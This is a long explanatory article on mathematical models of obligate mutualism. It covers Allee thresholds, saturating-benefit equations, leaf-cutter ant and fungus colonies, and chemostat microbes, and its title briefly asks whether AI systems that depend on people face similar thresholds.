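# Obligate mutualism and joint collapse: population thresholds when one partner declines, and whether AI faces them

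## When can one population not live without another?

In ecology, a mutualism is an interaction between two populations in which each does better with the other than without it. A mutualism is obligate if at least one of the populations dies out without its partner. Obligate mutualisms matter to conservation because the extinction of one species can cause the extinction of the other, and because mathematical models of these pairs usually contain a population threshold below which the pair does not recover. The same reasoning may apply to AI systems, which depend on people for power, chips and repairs.

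Leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they farm are a standard example. The ants strip so much foliage that *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture* (Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, 2024) calls them the primary herbivores of the American tropics. They use the leaves as compost for the fungus. According to Utah State University's *Ant Gardens* page, workers cut the leaves into pieces a millimetre or two across, crush them with saliva into a paste, and plant the paste with bits of fungus from an older part of the garden. The fungus breaks down cellulose and other plant matter that the ants cannot digest, and *The fungus Escovopsis* (Elliot, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) likens it to an external gut. It also grows nutrient-rich swellings, which the workers pick and feed to the larvae. In return the ants weed the garden, and other fungi quickly overrun it if the ants disappear.

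### Growth, crowding and equilibrium

Whether a population can live alone depends on its per-capita growth rate, which is births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. For ants, it is convenient to count each colony as an individual, since most workers never reproduce. If a forest holds 40 colonies, and 10 new colonies start and 6 die in a year, the per-capita growth rate is (10 − 6)/40, or 0.1 per year. Multiplying this rate by the number of colonies gives the growth of the whole population, here 4 colonies a year. Ecologists write this as dN/dt, the rate of change of the population's size N.

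No population keeps growing for ever. As the forest fills, colonies compete for leaves and nest sites, young colonies fail more often, and the per-capita rate falls. This is self-limitation, and the simplest way to write it is as a straight line:

per-capita growth rate = r − aN

Here r is the growth rate when there are too few colonies for crowding to matter, and a is how much each additional colony lowers that rate. With r = 0.5 and a = 0.01, growth stops at N = 50.

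At that size births and deaths cancel, so the population is at an equilibrium. This equilibrium is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. If a storm kills ten colonies, the remaining 40 grow at 0.1 per head, and if ten extra colonies arrive, the 60 shrink at the same rate. Zero is also an equilibrium, because an empty forest produces no new colonies, but it is unstable, because a few settlers would multiply at close to 0.5 a year and move the population away from it. The stable size, r/a, is the carrying capacity (K). Bose, Pal and Karmakar (2017), in *Allee dynamics*, describe this pattern, logistic growth, as monostable because it has a single stable outcome.

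### Obligate and facultative partners

Without their fungus, those colonies' larvae would starve and no colony would raise new queens. Old colonies would keep dying, so r would be negative however much room and foliage the forest offered. An obligate partner has a negative growth rate without the other species, so it dies out when that species is absent. A facultative partner benefits from the other species but has a positive growth rate without it, so it can persist alone. Hale and Valdovinos (2021) also classify partners by the sign of this growth rate in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, a review of some ninety years of models.

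Often only one partner in a mutualism is obligate. Schultz and colleagues count 247 living species of fungus-farming ants, including the leaf-cutters, and all are obligate farmers. Of these, 85 practise "lower" agriculture, feeding their gardens on droppings and dead plant and animal matter. Collectors have occasionally found mushrooms of the fungi these 85 species cultivate, or of very close relatives, growing with no ants nearby, so these fungi can apparently live without the ants.

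The leaf-cutters' fungus, *Leucoagaricus gongylophorus*, has been found only with ant nests, so Schultz and colleagues infer that it is obligate as well. A single wild specimen could overturn that inference, but *From Plants to Ants*, a 2021 study of the fats in the gardens, gives further support for it. The study reports that the fungus has lost genes and can no longer live as a decomposer, the way its closest free-living relatives do.

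The two-way dependence also arose long after ant farming began. Using DNA and fossils, Schultz and colleagues date the start of ant farming to about 66 million years ago and the first obligate crop to about 27 million years ago. Seasonally dry habitats were then spreading in South America and probably cut one cultivated population off from its wild relatives in the wet forest. On that dating, the crops could have survived without their farmers for roughly the first 39 million years of ant farming.

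Both partners can benefit from a relationship that only one of them needs to survive. Boucher, James and Keeler (1982), in *The Ecology of Mutualism*, write mutualism as +/+ and commensalism, where one side gains and the other is unaffected, as +/0. A lower fungus can live without its ants, but in the garden it gets food and protection. It also gets transport, since fungus-farming insects usually take a piece of the crop when they found a new colony. If these services leave the fungus better off, the pair is mutualistic even though only the ants would die out alone. If the fungus did just as well outside the nest, the ants would be its commensals.

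"Better off" has two definitions here, which Boucher and colleagues note had coexisted for decades. One compares the fitness of individuals that take part in the interaction with the fitness of those that do not. The other is based on how one population's growth changes with the number of its partners. The second is the relevant one for thresholds, which concern whole populations, but it is harder to test. Boucher and colleagues judged in 1982 that few studies had shown a gain for both species by either measure, and that most had only described what the partners exchange. In 2021, Hale and Valdovinos wrote that most empirical work still measures individuals.

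A population can also need a certain kind of partner to survive without needing one particular species. Some lineages of farming ants, for example, have taken up new fungi. Hale and Valdovinos suspect that most species have several possible partners but that many would still die out without any.

### Degrees of dependence

Classifying populations only as facultative or obligate hides a large difference between one that barely fails to replace itself alone and one that crashes. In 1978 the ecologists John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher proposed that partners lie along a continuum of dependence, with a second continuum for the strength of the interaction. They placed each population on the first continuum by its carrying capacity in the partner's absence, which is positive for a facultative partner and zero or negative for an obligate one.

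A negative carrying capacity measures a shortfall that a population's partner has to make up. Since K = r/a, if r is −0.5 and a is 0.01, K is −50. Plotted against population size, the per-capita growth rate then starts below zero and slopes further down, so the line reaches zero only if it is extended left to −50. Help from a partner raises the whole line and moves the crossing point to the right. Once the help adds more than 0.5 to the per-capita rate, the crossing point becomes positive, and a real population can exist there.

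The table below gives three populations with the same self-limitation, a = 0.01. The last column shows the size at which each settles if its partner adds 0.8 to its per-capita growth rate.

| Growth rate alone (r) | Carrying capacity alone (K) | Help needed to persist | Equilibrium with help of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (facultative) | 50 | none | 130 |
| −0.1 (mildly obligate) | −10 | more than 0.1 | 70 |
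| −0.5 (strongly obligate) | −50 | more than 0.5 | 30 |

Whittaker's earlier model gave obligate partners a carrying capacity (K) of zero, which erases the difference between the second and third rows and causes problems in any equation that divides by K. Negative values avoid both problems, but ecologists have moved away from them. Cropp and Norbury, in *Ecological Modelling*, find carrying capacity less useful for mutualism than for competition or predation, and Hale and Valdovinos treat inferring obligacy directly from K as an outdated convention. The sign of r gives the same answer and is easier to interpret.

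The help in the table is a fixed amount. In nature it depends on how many partners there are, and modeling this requires an equation for each species.

### Too few of one's own kind

A population can also fail because it is rare, with no second species involved. Suppose every colony's fungus is secure, but colonies are so sparse that young queens seldom find mates. The per-capita growth rate then rises with density at first, as mating becomes easier, and falls only later, as crowding sets in. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after Warder Allee, an American zoologist who wrote widely on animal cooperation. Bose and colleagues list mate shortage as one cause, along with less efficient feeding and weaker defence against predators.

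In a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks when its density is below a critical value, the Allee threshold, and grows when it is above. A common equation for it is

dN/dt = rN(N/T − 1)(1 − N/K)

where T is the Allee threshold and K the carrying capacity. The last bracket is ordinary self-limitation, because the straight line r − aN is the same thing as r(1 − N/K). The middle bracket is the addition, and it is negative whenever N is below T. Its presence also changes the meaning of r: in a nearly empty forest the middle bracket is close to −1, so r is now the rate at which a very sparse population declines. With r = 1, T = 20 and K = 100, the arithmetic runs as follows.

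| N | N/T − 1 | 1 − N/K | Per-capita growth rate | dN/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −4.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| 120 | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | −120 |

A population of ten colonies is too small and shrinks, while one of fifty is large enough to grow. At 120 colonies the forest is overfull, and the population falls back. It loses 120 colonies per unit of time only at first, and the loss slows as the population nears 100. The formula also exaggerates this loss, because its middle bracket multiplies the effect of crowding by five. Plain logistic growth with the same r and K would give a loss of 24.

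This equation has three equilibria. The population is stable at 100 and now also at zero, since a handful of settlers dies out. The equilibrium at 20 is unstable. A population of exactly 20 would stay there, but one of 19 would decline to extinction and one of 21 would grow towards 100. The system is therefore bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions and the starting population determines which one it reaches.

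A weak Allee effect has no threshold because rarity slows per-capita growth without making it negative. Bose and colleagues write the equation as ρN(N − θ)(1 − N/K), which matches the version above when θ = T and ρ = r/T. The effect is weak when θ is between −K and zero. With θ = −20, ρ = 0.05 and K = 100, the per-capita rate is about 1 in a nearly empty forest, peaks at 1.8 when there are 40 colonies, and falls to zero at 100. A few settlers would still succeed, but more slowly than they would with more colonies around them.

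*Allee effect in models of interacting species* (2021) describes the term "Allee effect" as lacking a clear definition, and credits Stephens and colleagues with separating component from demographic Allee effects. A component effect harms one part of life, such as mating, while a demographic effect lowers the per-capita growth rate. A component effect does not always cause a demographic one. In a sparse forest, for example, queens may miss matings while the surviving colonies have more leaves each, and the extra food may make up for the lost matings. Only a demographic effect strong enough to push growth below zero creates a threshold.

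Such a population can live without another species if it has enough members of its own. The colonies in the table hold steady at 100 on their own, whereas an obligate partner left alone shrinks at every density. Hale and Valdovinos distinguish an Allee effect, which comes from a population's own rarity, from a partner-density threshold, which is the density of one partner below which the other cannot persist. This threshold can exist even if neither species has trouble finding mates.

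When leaf-cutter ants and their fungus are both common, each keeps the other's numbers up, and both can thrive indefinitely. Both may die out once either becomes rare, even if the other is still abundant.

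## How does mutual need create a threshold for both?

A partner that has become rare gives little help. If each population needs the other's help to survive, a shortage of one slows the growth of the other, which then declines and gives less help in return.

### Help in proportion to numbers

The simplest assumption is that twice as many partners give twice as much help. Take two obligate partners that are identical in growth, crowding and usefulness to each other, and start them at equal densities. They stay equal, so one equation describes both:

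dN/dt = N(−d + βN − sN)

Here d is the rate at which each population would shrink alone, β is how much each member of one population adds to the other's per-capita growth rate, and s is self-limitation (called a earlier). The per-capita growth rate is therefore −d + (β − s)N, a straight line in N that starts below zero.

If β is smaller than s, the line slopes further down because every increase in numbers adds more crowding than help, and both populations die out from any starting point. If β is larger than s, the line slopes up and reaches zero at N = d/(β − s). With d = 0.25, s = 1 and β = 2, that density is 0.25. The units are arbitrary, so 0.25 could stand for 250 colonies. Two populations that both start at 0.2 shrink, while two that both start at 0.3 grow.

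Above the threshold, the populations grow without limit. Per-capita growth rises with numbers, so the populations grow faster than exponentially, and a pair that starts at 0.5 each reaches infinity after about 2.8 units of time. According to Hale and Valdovinos, Gause and Witt, who proposed the first mutualism model in 1935, already thought infinite populations unreasonable, and the ecologist Robert May later called the result a "silly solution". Vandermeer and Boucher defended it as informative, because unlimited growth at least means that the pair persists.

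The linear model also cannot describe a pair that settles at a steady size when common and dies out when rare. *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism* (Graves, Peckham and Pastor, 2006) sets out this fault for partners that need not be identical. The model can have stable coexistence but no threshold when the product of the two self-limitation coefficients is larger than the product of the two benefit coefficients, and a threshold but no stable coexistence when the benefit product is larger.

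The review by Hale and Valdovinos is inconsistent about when two obligate partners in a linear model have a threshold. According to the main text, they have one when benefits are strong and always go extinct when benefits are weak, which matches the algebra above. A caption to the diagrams of these models reverses the two cases.

### Help with a ceiling

In nature help runs into limits. A bee needs time to handle each flower, and a garden of fungus can digest only so many leaves in a day. Adding a ceiling gives these equations for two partners:

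dN₁/dt = N₁(−d₁ + b·N₂/(h + N₂) − s·N₁)

dN₂/dt = N₂(−d₂ + b·N₁/(h + N₁) − s·N₂)

García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions*, trace this form to a 1989 model by Wright, in which handling time sets the ceiling.

The first and last terms in each bracket are familiar. Population 1 would shrink at the rate d₁ if it were alone and uncrowded, and s·N₁ is the cost of its own crowding. The middle term is the help. Its ceiling is b, the most that any number of partners can add to per-capita growth, and h is the partner density that delivers half of b. With b = 3 and h = 1, the help rises like this:

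| Partner density | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to per-capita growth | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.73 |

At low density, help is almost proportional to numbers, as in the linear model. Later additions bring less and less.

Population 1 holds steady where its bracket equals zero, which rearranges to

N₁ = (b·N₂/(h + N₂) − d₁)/s

Ecologists call this the zero-growth curve of population 1. For each density of population 2, it gives the density at which population 1 stays constant. Population 1 grows below that density and shrinks above it.

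If both partners have d = 0.25, s = 1, h = 1 and b = 3, the zero-growth curve of population 1 is N₁ = 3N₂/(1 + N₂) − 0.25. On this curve, N₁ is positive only when N₂ exceeds d·h/(b − d), or about 0.091. Below that threshold, population 1 shrinks even without crowding. As N₂ increases, the curve levels off toward 2.75, the most that population 1 could sustain with unlimited partners. The zero-growth curve of population 2 is the mirror image.

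Both species can coexist at equilibrium only where the two curves cross, because both populations must hold steady at once. For identical partners, the curves can cross only at equal densities. More partners always raise the density a population can sustain, so if population 1 were larger, population 2 would have the more abundant partner and would have to be the larger one, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a larger population 2.

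Setting N₁ = N₂ = N and multiplying out gives a quadratic:

sN² − (b − d − sh)N + dh = 0

In the example, this is N² − 1.75N + 0.25 = 0. Its solutions are N = (1.75 ± √2.0625)/2, or about 1.59 and 0.157.

### How much help the pair needs

The two crossings exist only if the ceiling on help is high enough. Solving the same equation for b gives the ceiling at which two populations of size N would just hold steady:

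b = d + sh + sN + dh/N

With the example's numbers the right-hand side is 1.25 + N + 0.25/N. It is large for big populations, which have to overcome their own crowding. It is also large for small ones, because scarce partners deliver only a sliver of b. Between these extremes it has a minimum, at N = √(dh/s), and there it equals (√(sh) + √d)². When h = 1, the condition for coexistence is therefore

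b > (√s + √d)²

With s = 1 and d = 0.25, the pair needs a ceiling of 1.5², or 2.25. If partners were unlimited and there were no crowding, a ceiling just above 0.25 would offset each population's decline. The required ceiling is nine times as high because real partners are finite and crowd one another.

| Ceiling on help (b) | Lower crossing | Upper crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
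| 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 3.68 |

At exactly 2.25 the two crossings meet at a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, which matters most when conditions change over time. Above 2.25 the crossings move apart, but their product stays at dh/s, here 0.25, so when the upper one rises, the lower one falls by the same factor. Hale and Valdovinos report the same pattern across the models they reviewed, where stronger interactions lower the density at which the pair collapses.

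### Two fates from the same conditions

For a pair at equal densities, the per-capita growth rate in the example can be factorised:

(N − 0.157)(1.593 − N)/(1 + N)

This has the form of the Allee equation in the previous section, apart from the denominator, with 0.157 as the threshold T and 1.593 as the carrying capacity K. Two partners in balance therefore behave like a single population with a strong Allee effect. Both grow between 0.157 and 1.593, and both shrink back above 1.593. Below 0.157 both shrink towards zero, because they help each other less as their numbers fall while the rate d stays at 0.25. The system is bistable and settles at either joint extinction or coexistence at 1.59 each.

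Most real pairs have unequal densities, so one density is not enough to predict the outcome. On a plot of N₂ against N₁, the lower crossing is a saddle point, which attracts the populations from some directions and repels them in others. Near it, a difference between the partners' densities shrinks at a rate of about 0.51 per unit of time, while a surplus or deficit shared by both grows at about 0.19. Starting points on one line, the separatrix, lead exactly to the saddle. This line passes through (0.157, 0.157) and bends towards each axis, so an abundance of one partner can offset a scarcity of the other, within limits. Starting points above the line lead to coexistence and those below it to extinction. García-Algarra and colleagues call the saddle the "extinction threshold" and the line the "survival watershed".

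The equations have no convenient exact solution when the two populations start at different densities, but they can be solved approximately in small time steps. If population 1 starts at 3 and population 2 at 0.05, the per-capita growth rate of population 1 is −0.25 + 3 × 0.05/1.05 − 3, or −3.11, and that of population 2 is −0.25 + 3 × 3/4 − 0.05, or 1.95. Over a hundredth of a unit of time, population 1 falls by 3 × 3.11 × 0.01, to 2.907, and population 2 rises by 0.05 × 1.95 × 0.01, to 0.051. The new densities are then used to calculate the growth rates for the next step. The table shows the outcome from this start and from one where population 2 begins at 0.005.

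| Time | N₁ from (3, 0.05) | N₂ from (3, 0.05) | N₁ from (3, 0.005) | N₂ from (3, 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.050 | 3.00 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

In both runs the abundant partner starts at 3, more than even unlimited help could sustain, so it crashes at once while the rare partner multiplies. When the rare partner starts at 0.05, it recovers in time. It passes 0.3 while the abundant partner is still near 0.6, and both then climb to 1.59.

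Starting from 0.005, it does not. The rare partner grows nearly fifteenfold, to a peak of about 0.074 at time 6. By then population 1 has fallen to 0.12 and its help is worth only 0.32, which the rare partner's own losses and crowding cancel out. Both populations are now below 0.157, and they decline together. Until that peak, someone counting only the rare species would have seen only growth. Hale and Valdovinos conclude from such cases that conservationists may have to add to a rare population that is already growing in order to save its abundant partner.

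When population 1 starts at 3, the separatrix lies between N₂ = 0.0075 and N₂ = 0.01. Starting with more of population 1 lowers this threshold only to about 0.004, because a very crowded population collapses before it has time to help population 2 much.

### How far the result generalises

Models built on quite different assumptions have the same structure, which is better evidence about mutualism in general than one set of equations with convenient numbers. Hale and Valdovinos found that nearly all the models with stable coexistence at high density also had a threshold at low density if at least one partner was obligate. This held whether help levelled off because partners were plentiful, because the recipients were crowded, or both. When both partners were facultative, the threshold disappeared, except in a few highly nonlinear models where the pair could settle at either of two densities.

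The review covers models of closed, well-mixed populations without age structure, so their agreement partly reflects these shared simplifications. But Hale and Valdovinos also cite models outside those limits, including some with spatial structure, that have thresholds too.

Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025) give a reason for the agreement in *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions in a Mutualistic Context*. They assumed no particular formula, only that each species has one continuous zero-growth curve, that its growth changes sign across the curve, and that the two curves cross cleanly. They proved that if crowding always slows each population's growth, the crossings alternate along the curves between stable points and saddles, so a pair with two crossings must have one of each. The exact shape of the help affects where the threshold lies, but it cannot make both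 crossings stable.

García-Algarra and colleagues wrote that the two crossings exist only in a "very limited region" of parameters in Wright's model, and that finding an example took considerable tuning. Their example barely qualifies, because its ceiling on help is 0.2 and their other values (d = 0.1, s = 0.001 and h of about 15) put the minimum ceiling, (√(sh) + √d)², at 0.193. But any higher ceiling would also have worked. With a ceiling of 1, the crossings would lie at about 1.7 and 883, and on a plot large enough to show the upper one, the lower one would be almost indistinguishable from zero. The difficulty of finding a threshold by eye may therefore come more from the plots than from the model.

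Graves and colleagues raised a similar worry in a different way. They used help that levels off exponentially and mapped the outcomes for every combination of the growth rates the two partners would have alone. Two obligate partners could coexist in only a tiny part of the map, so Graves and colleagues suggested that such pairs may be rare in nature. That suggestion concerns whether obligate pairs can exist at all, and it is tentative because the map covers only one choice of the other parameters. Wherever the map showed two obligate partners coexisting, they had a threshold.

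### Leaf-cutter ants

Kang, Makiyama and colleagues (2011), in *Mathematical Modeling on Obligate Mutualism*, built a model for a single young leaf-cutter colony, so the quantities in it are the biomass of the ants, A, and of their fungus, F, inside one nest:

dA/dt = A(r_a·F − d_a·A)

dF/dt = F(r_f·wA²/(k + wA²) − d_f·F − r_c·A)

The ants grow by eating fungus, and their mortality rises with crowding. The fungus loses mass to crowding and to the ants that eat it. Its growth depends on the square of the ant biomass because some ants must fetch leaves while others tend the fungus. At low numbers, halving the ants halves both the foragers and the gardeners, so the garden grows a quarter as fast. The constant k sets how many ants are needed for half the maximum growth. The factor w measures the division of labour and is largest when workers split evenly between the two tasks.

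Joint extinction is always stable in this model. Coexistence requires

w > 4k·((r_c·r_a + d_f·d_a)/(r_a·r_f))²

and when this holds there are again two crossings, an unstable lower one and a stable upper one. Kang and colleagues conclude that a colony can fail either because its workers divide their labour badly or because it starts too small.

The model's curves matched measurements of laboratory colonies well from the sixth week, when the first workers emerge, to the twenty-ninth, except in the first few weeks, when the measurements left out eggs, larvae and pupae. With the parameters used for those curves, the lower crossing is at a biomass of about 0.003 for both ants and fungus. The simulated colony started far above this, at 0.05 for ants and 0.3 for fungus. With the same parameters, w has to exceed only about 0.0007, and the simulation used 0.2, so almost any division of labour would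 have been good enough.

Hale and Valdovinos cite this study as a direct observation of a threshold in fungus gardens. The match with growing colonies is weaker evidence, because it tests the model only on the side of the threshold where colonies survive. The threshold's position is also nearly proportional to k, which Kang and colleagues could not measure and inferred from the fit. They considered values from 0.001 to 10 plausible before settling on 0.002.

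### Microbes in a chemostat

A chemostat is a vessel that receives fresh nutrient and loses its contents at the same steady rate, so microbes must grow fast enough to replace the cells that wash out. In *Global dynamics and bifurcation analysis of a chemostat model with obligate mutualism*, Mtar and Fekih-Salem (2026) modelled two species in such a vessel. Each grows only in the presence of the other, but they also compete for a single nutrient.

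Washout, the loss of both species, is stable at every nutrient supply in this model. If cells leave the vessel only with the outflow, the coexistence states appear in pairs at a fold, one stable and one unstable. With an outflow rate of 0.2, the fold occurs when the inflow nutrient concentration reaches about 0.17. Above that level, the vessel has the same two outcomes as the symmetric example.

When cells also die, at rates of 0.8 and 1.5 for the two species, the pair of coexistence states appears only at a concentration of about 2.85. Both states are unstable at first, so the microbes still wash out. The upper state becomes stable at about 3.24. Just below that point, the two populations can instead rise and fall in a lasting cycle. In a narrow range of conditions, they can either wash out or settle into one of two different cycles.

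These cycles could not occur in the two-equation model with saturating help. Graves and colleagues show that no pair in which each species only helps the other can cycle, because a loop on a plot of N₂ against N₁ would have to run clockwise to satisfy one equation and anticlockwise to satisfy the other. In the chemostat, the partners also take each other's food, and the nutrient is a third quantity that can lag behind the two populations. Without cell death, nutrient and cells all leave at the same rate, so their total settles to a constant and the nutrient can be calculated from the populations. With cell death, cells are lost faster than nutrient, so the nutrient remains a separate quantity.

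The oscillations occur only in a narrow range, from about 3.232 to 3.238 at an outflow rate of 0.2, and the calculations use a single set of biological parameters without experimental support. The main lesson for thresholds is that a coexistence state can exist in the model over a wide range of conditions (here from 2.85 to 3.23) in which every real culture would die out.

### What would remove the threshold

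More help from a partner lowers the threshold but does not remove it. In the symmetric example, the lower crossing is roughly dh/(b − d − sh) when b is large, which shrinks as b grows but never reaches zero.

Removing the losses that each partner suffers alone can remove the threshold. If d is zero, the lower crossing moves to zero, and any pair, however small, grows to a density of 2 each. Wang and Wu (2015), in *Stability of Mutualisms in a Lattice Gas System of Two Species*, proved a similar result for partners that also compete for space. When unaided births exactly balanced deaths and help was strong, the two species coexisted from any starting point where both were present. With deaths 20 per cent higher and the same strength of help, the threshold returned. No real population would stay in exact balance, but the result shows that barely obligate partners have very low thresholds. In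 the example, cutting d from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the balanced threshold from 0.157 to 0.005.

Whether a threshold exists also depends on how the partners' help to each other changes at low numbers. In the model by Kang and colleagues, neither the ants nor the fungus has a fixed death rate, and without its partner each declines more slowly as it becomes sparse. They still have a threshold because, when ants are few, the garden's growth falls with the square of their number, while the amount they eat falls only in proportion to it.

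Immigration is a more practical remedy. If both species in the symmetric example arrive from elsewhere at 0.009 per unit of time, about 0.6 per cent of their coexistence density, the arrivals slightly exceed the pair's greatest net loss at any density below the threshold. Extinction is then no longer a stable outcome, and the populations grow to coexistence from any starting density. A supply of substitute partners can have the same effect, as can a partner that is able to live alone, provided its density stays high enough to support the other species (above 0.091 in the example).

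## Whose scarcity triggers the collapse?

Adding individuals can rescue a failing pair, but which species to add depends on why the pair is failing. Hale and Valdovinos distinguish three causes. A population may be too rare to attract its partner, its partner may be too rare to sustain it, or its partner may be so common that it takes more than it gives. An obligate population shrinks in all three cases, so the causes are easy to confuse, and the wrong remedy can fail to help or speed the decline.

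### Too rare to attract a partner

In the saturating model, the help each individual receives depends only on how many partners there are, so a small population with many partners grows quickly. Pollination often works differently because many plants cannot fertilise themselves. They set seed only when a bee brings pollen from another plant of the same species, so a lone plant sets no seed even when there are many bees.

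Hale, Maes and Valdovinos (2022), in *Simple Mechanisms of Plant Reproductive Benefits Yield Different Dynamics*, compared pollination with seed dispersal, in which animals eat fruit and drop the seeds elsewhere. They gave pollinators and dispersers the same foraging behaviour. If A animals search for P plants, with a search efficiency a and a handling time h for each plant, the total number of visits per unit of time is

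V = aAP/(1 + ahP)

Pollination adds m·V/(1 + V) to the plants' per-capita growth rate, where m is the most it can add. For seed dispersal, Hale and colleagues replaced V with V/P, the number of visits per plant, because an animal can move a plant's seeds without visiting a second plant.

As the plants become rare, V falls to zero, and so does the benefit from pollination. The benefit from dispersal depends on V/P, which approaches aA, so the last few plants still benefit from dispersers. In one of the paper's examples, an obligate plant has a growth rate of −0.25 without pollinators, m is 0.5, a is 0.8 and h is 1. With a pollinator density of 10, the plants decline whenever their density is below about 0.15. With a pollinator density of 100, they decline below about 0.013. More pollinators lower this threshold but do not remove it. If the same values described a plant that needed dispersers,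 a disperser density of 10 would add about 0.44 to the growth rate of the last few plants, more than offsetting the loss of 0.25.

Obligate plants therefore have an Allee threshold of their own if they need animals for pollination, but not if they need them for seed dispersal. If plants can reproduce well enough by self-fertilisation or wind, their populations can grow without animals, so rarity does not drive them extinct either.

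This contrast follows almost directly from the choice between V and V/P, so it is only as reliable as the biology behind that choice. That biology is well supported for pollination. Hale and colleagues cite field observations of Allee effects in plants that cannot use their own pollen, and note that sparse plants may get worse visits as well as fewer, since pollen from other species dilutes their own. Rarity even has an advantage for seed-dispersed plants, because the seed predators and diseases that gather around parent plants become less of a threat. But if birds ignored isolated fruit trees, seed-dispersed plants would have the same problem as pollinated ones.

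The remedy for a population that has fallen below its Allee threshold is to add to that population, in this case the plants. Extra pollinators can help if the plants are only slightly below their threshold, but a handful of scattered plants would need an enormous number of pollinators to make up for the missing neighbours.

### Too few partners to sustain it

A partner-density threshold can produce the opposite pattern, in which the abundant species declines while the rare one grows. In that case, Hale and Valdovinos advise adding individuals of the rare species, even though it is already growing.

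This remedy can require a much larger addition if it comes late. In the earlier example of two obligate partners, the pair that started at densities of 3 and 0.005 died out. Raising the rare partner from 0.005 to 0.01 at the start would have saved both. By time 6, when the rare partner peaked at 0.074, saving the pair would have required raising it to about 0.20, an addition about 25 times as large.

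Adding to the abundant species instead would have required far more individuals, since most of them would die from crowding before the rare species could benefit from them.

An experiment can distinguish a shortage of partners from an Allee effect by holding the partner's density fixed and high. If a sparse population still shrinks, its own rarity may be the cause. If it grows, a shortage of partners is probably causing the decline in the wild. Field counts of both species are less informative, because when two obligate partners decline together, each population shrinks at low density under either cause.

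### Too many partners

Mutualists often feed on what their partners produce, and producing it can drain the partners' resources. Mian and colleagues give the example of plants that feed ants in return for protection. If there are too few ants, the plants are poorly defended. If there are too many, feeding them can harm the plants more than the protection helps. According to *Population dynamics and mutualism* (2002), as a partner's density increases, its net effect is likely either to rise and level off, as in the saturating model, or to rise and then fall.

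Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, modelled the cost explicitly. With their conversion factors set to 1, the per-capita growth rate of species 1 is

r₁ + a·M₂/(h + M₂) − β·M₂/(e + M₁) − s·M₁

where M₁ and M₂ are the two densities. The second term is the familiar saturating help, with a as its ceiling. The third is the cost of supplying species 2. It keeps rising with the number of consumers, and it is heavier when M₁ is small, because fewer individuals share the burden.

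In the paper's example of two obligate partners, a is 0.9, β is 0.2, and h and e are both 0.3. Suppose species 1 has a density of 0.1. If species 2 has a density of 0.5, species 1 gets a benefit of 0.56 and a loss of 0.25, so it grows. If species 2 has a density of 1.5, the benefit and loss are equal. At a density of 5, the benefit is 0.85 and the loss is 2.5, so species 1 declines rapidly. Species 2 may flourish for a while, but it then dies out too because it can't survive without species 1.

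Scarcity alone does not cause a collapse in this example. Holland and DeAngelis represent an obligate species by setting its growth rate without its partner to zero, so two balanced populations grow from any density until they reach about 70 each. Both populations die out, however, if they start far enough out of balance. The equations have unstable equilibria at which one species has a density of about 25 and the other about 83. If each species' growth rate without its partner were negative, as in the definition of an obligate partner used here, scarcity could also cause the pair to collapse.

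A facultative species that overexploits its partner to extinction persists at the lower density it can reach alone, while an obligate one eventually dies out too. If only one species supplies food, as when a plant feeds the animals that disperse its seeds, only the consumer can overexploit the other. Hale and Valdovinos add that the two populations may cycle instead of dying out, because the consumers decline after depleting their partner, which gives it a chance to recover.

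This is the most speculative of the three causes. Holland and DeAngelis expect overexploitation by obligate consumers to be uncommon and doubt that growing numbers of fruit-eating animals would ever drive a plant extinct, although the equations allow it. The cost term is a simple starting assumption that they did not fit to any real pair of species.

When a species is overexploited, the remedy is to bring the two densities closer together, either by adding to that species or by removing some of its partners. Removal makes sense only in this case, because in a model where each species only helps the other, starting with more of either one never leaves the pair worse off. Adding partners can also help show why a sparse population is shrinking among plentiful partners, since it would slow a decline caused by an Allee effect and speed one caused by overexploitation.

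### When only one partner is obligate

Apart from costs, the outcome depends on how abundant each partner would be alone. If population 2 in the saturating model is facultative, it has a positive growth rate r₂ without its partner and settles at K = r₂/s.

Now introduce a few members of the obligate population 1. They are too few to crowd one another or to change the density of population 2, so their per-capita growth rate is bK/(h + K) − d. They increase if

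bK/(h + K) > d

which is the same as K > dh/(b − d), the partner density that an obligate population needs in order to persist. With the earlier values (d = 0.25, b = 3 and h = s = 1), the critical K is 1/11, or about 0.091. If K is higher, the obligate population can grow from a single individual and there is no threshold. (A real lone individual might still die by accident, which these equations ignore.)

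The same condition applies in the foraging models of Hale and colleagues when an obligate animal feeds on a facultative plant. In one seed-dispersal example, the plants alone would settle at a density of 0.75, but the animals need 1.16 to replace themselves, so the pair has a threshold. If the animals found fruit about 55 per cent more efficiently, a plant density of 0.75 would be enough and the threshold would disappear. Habitat loss can have the opposite effect by making the remaining plants harder to find.

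If K is below 1/11, the obligate population cannot grow when it is rare, but it may persist if it starts with enough members. Suppose K is 0.05 and the facultative partner gains the same saturating benefit, with b = 3. At a density of 0.05, population 2 provides help worth 0.14, less than the 0.25 that population 1 loses. But a larger population 1 raises the density of population 2, which then provides more help.

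The two zero-growth curves are now

N₁ = 3N₂/(1 + N₂) − 0.25

N₂ = K + 3N₁/(1 + N₁)

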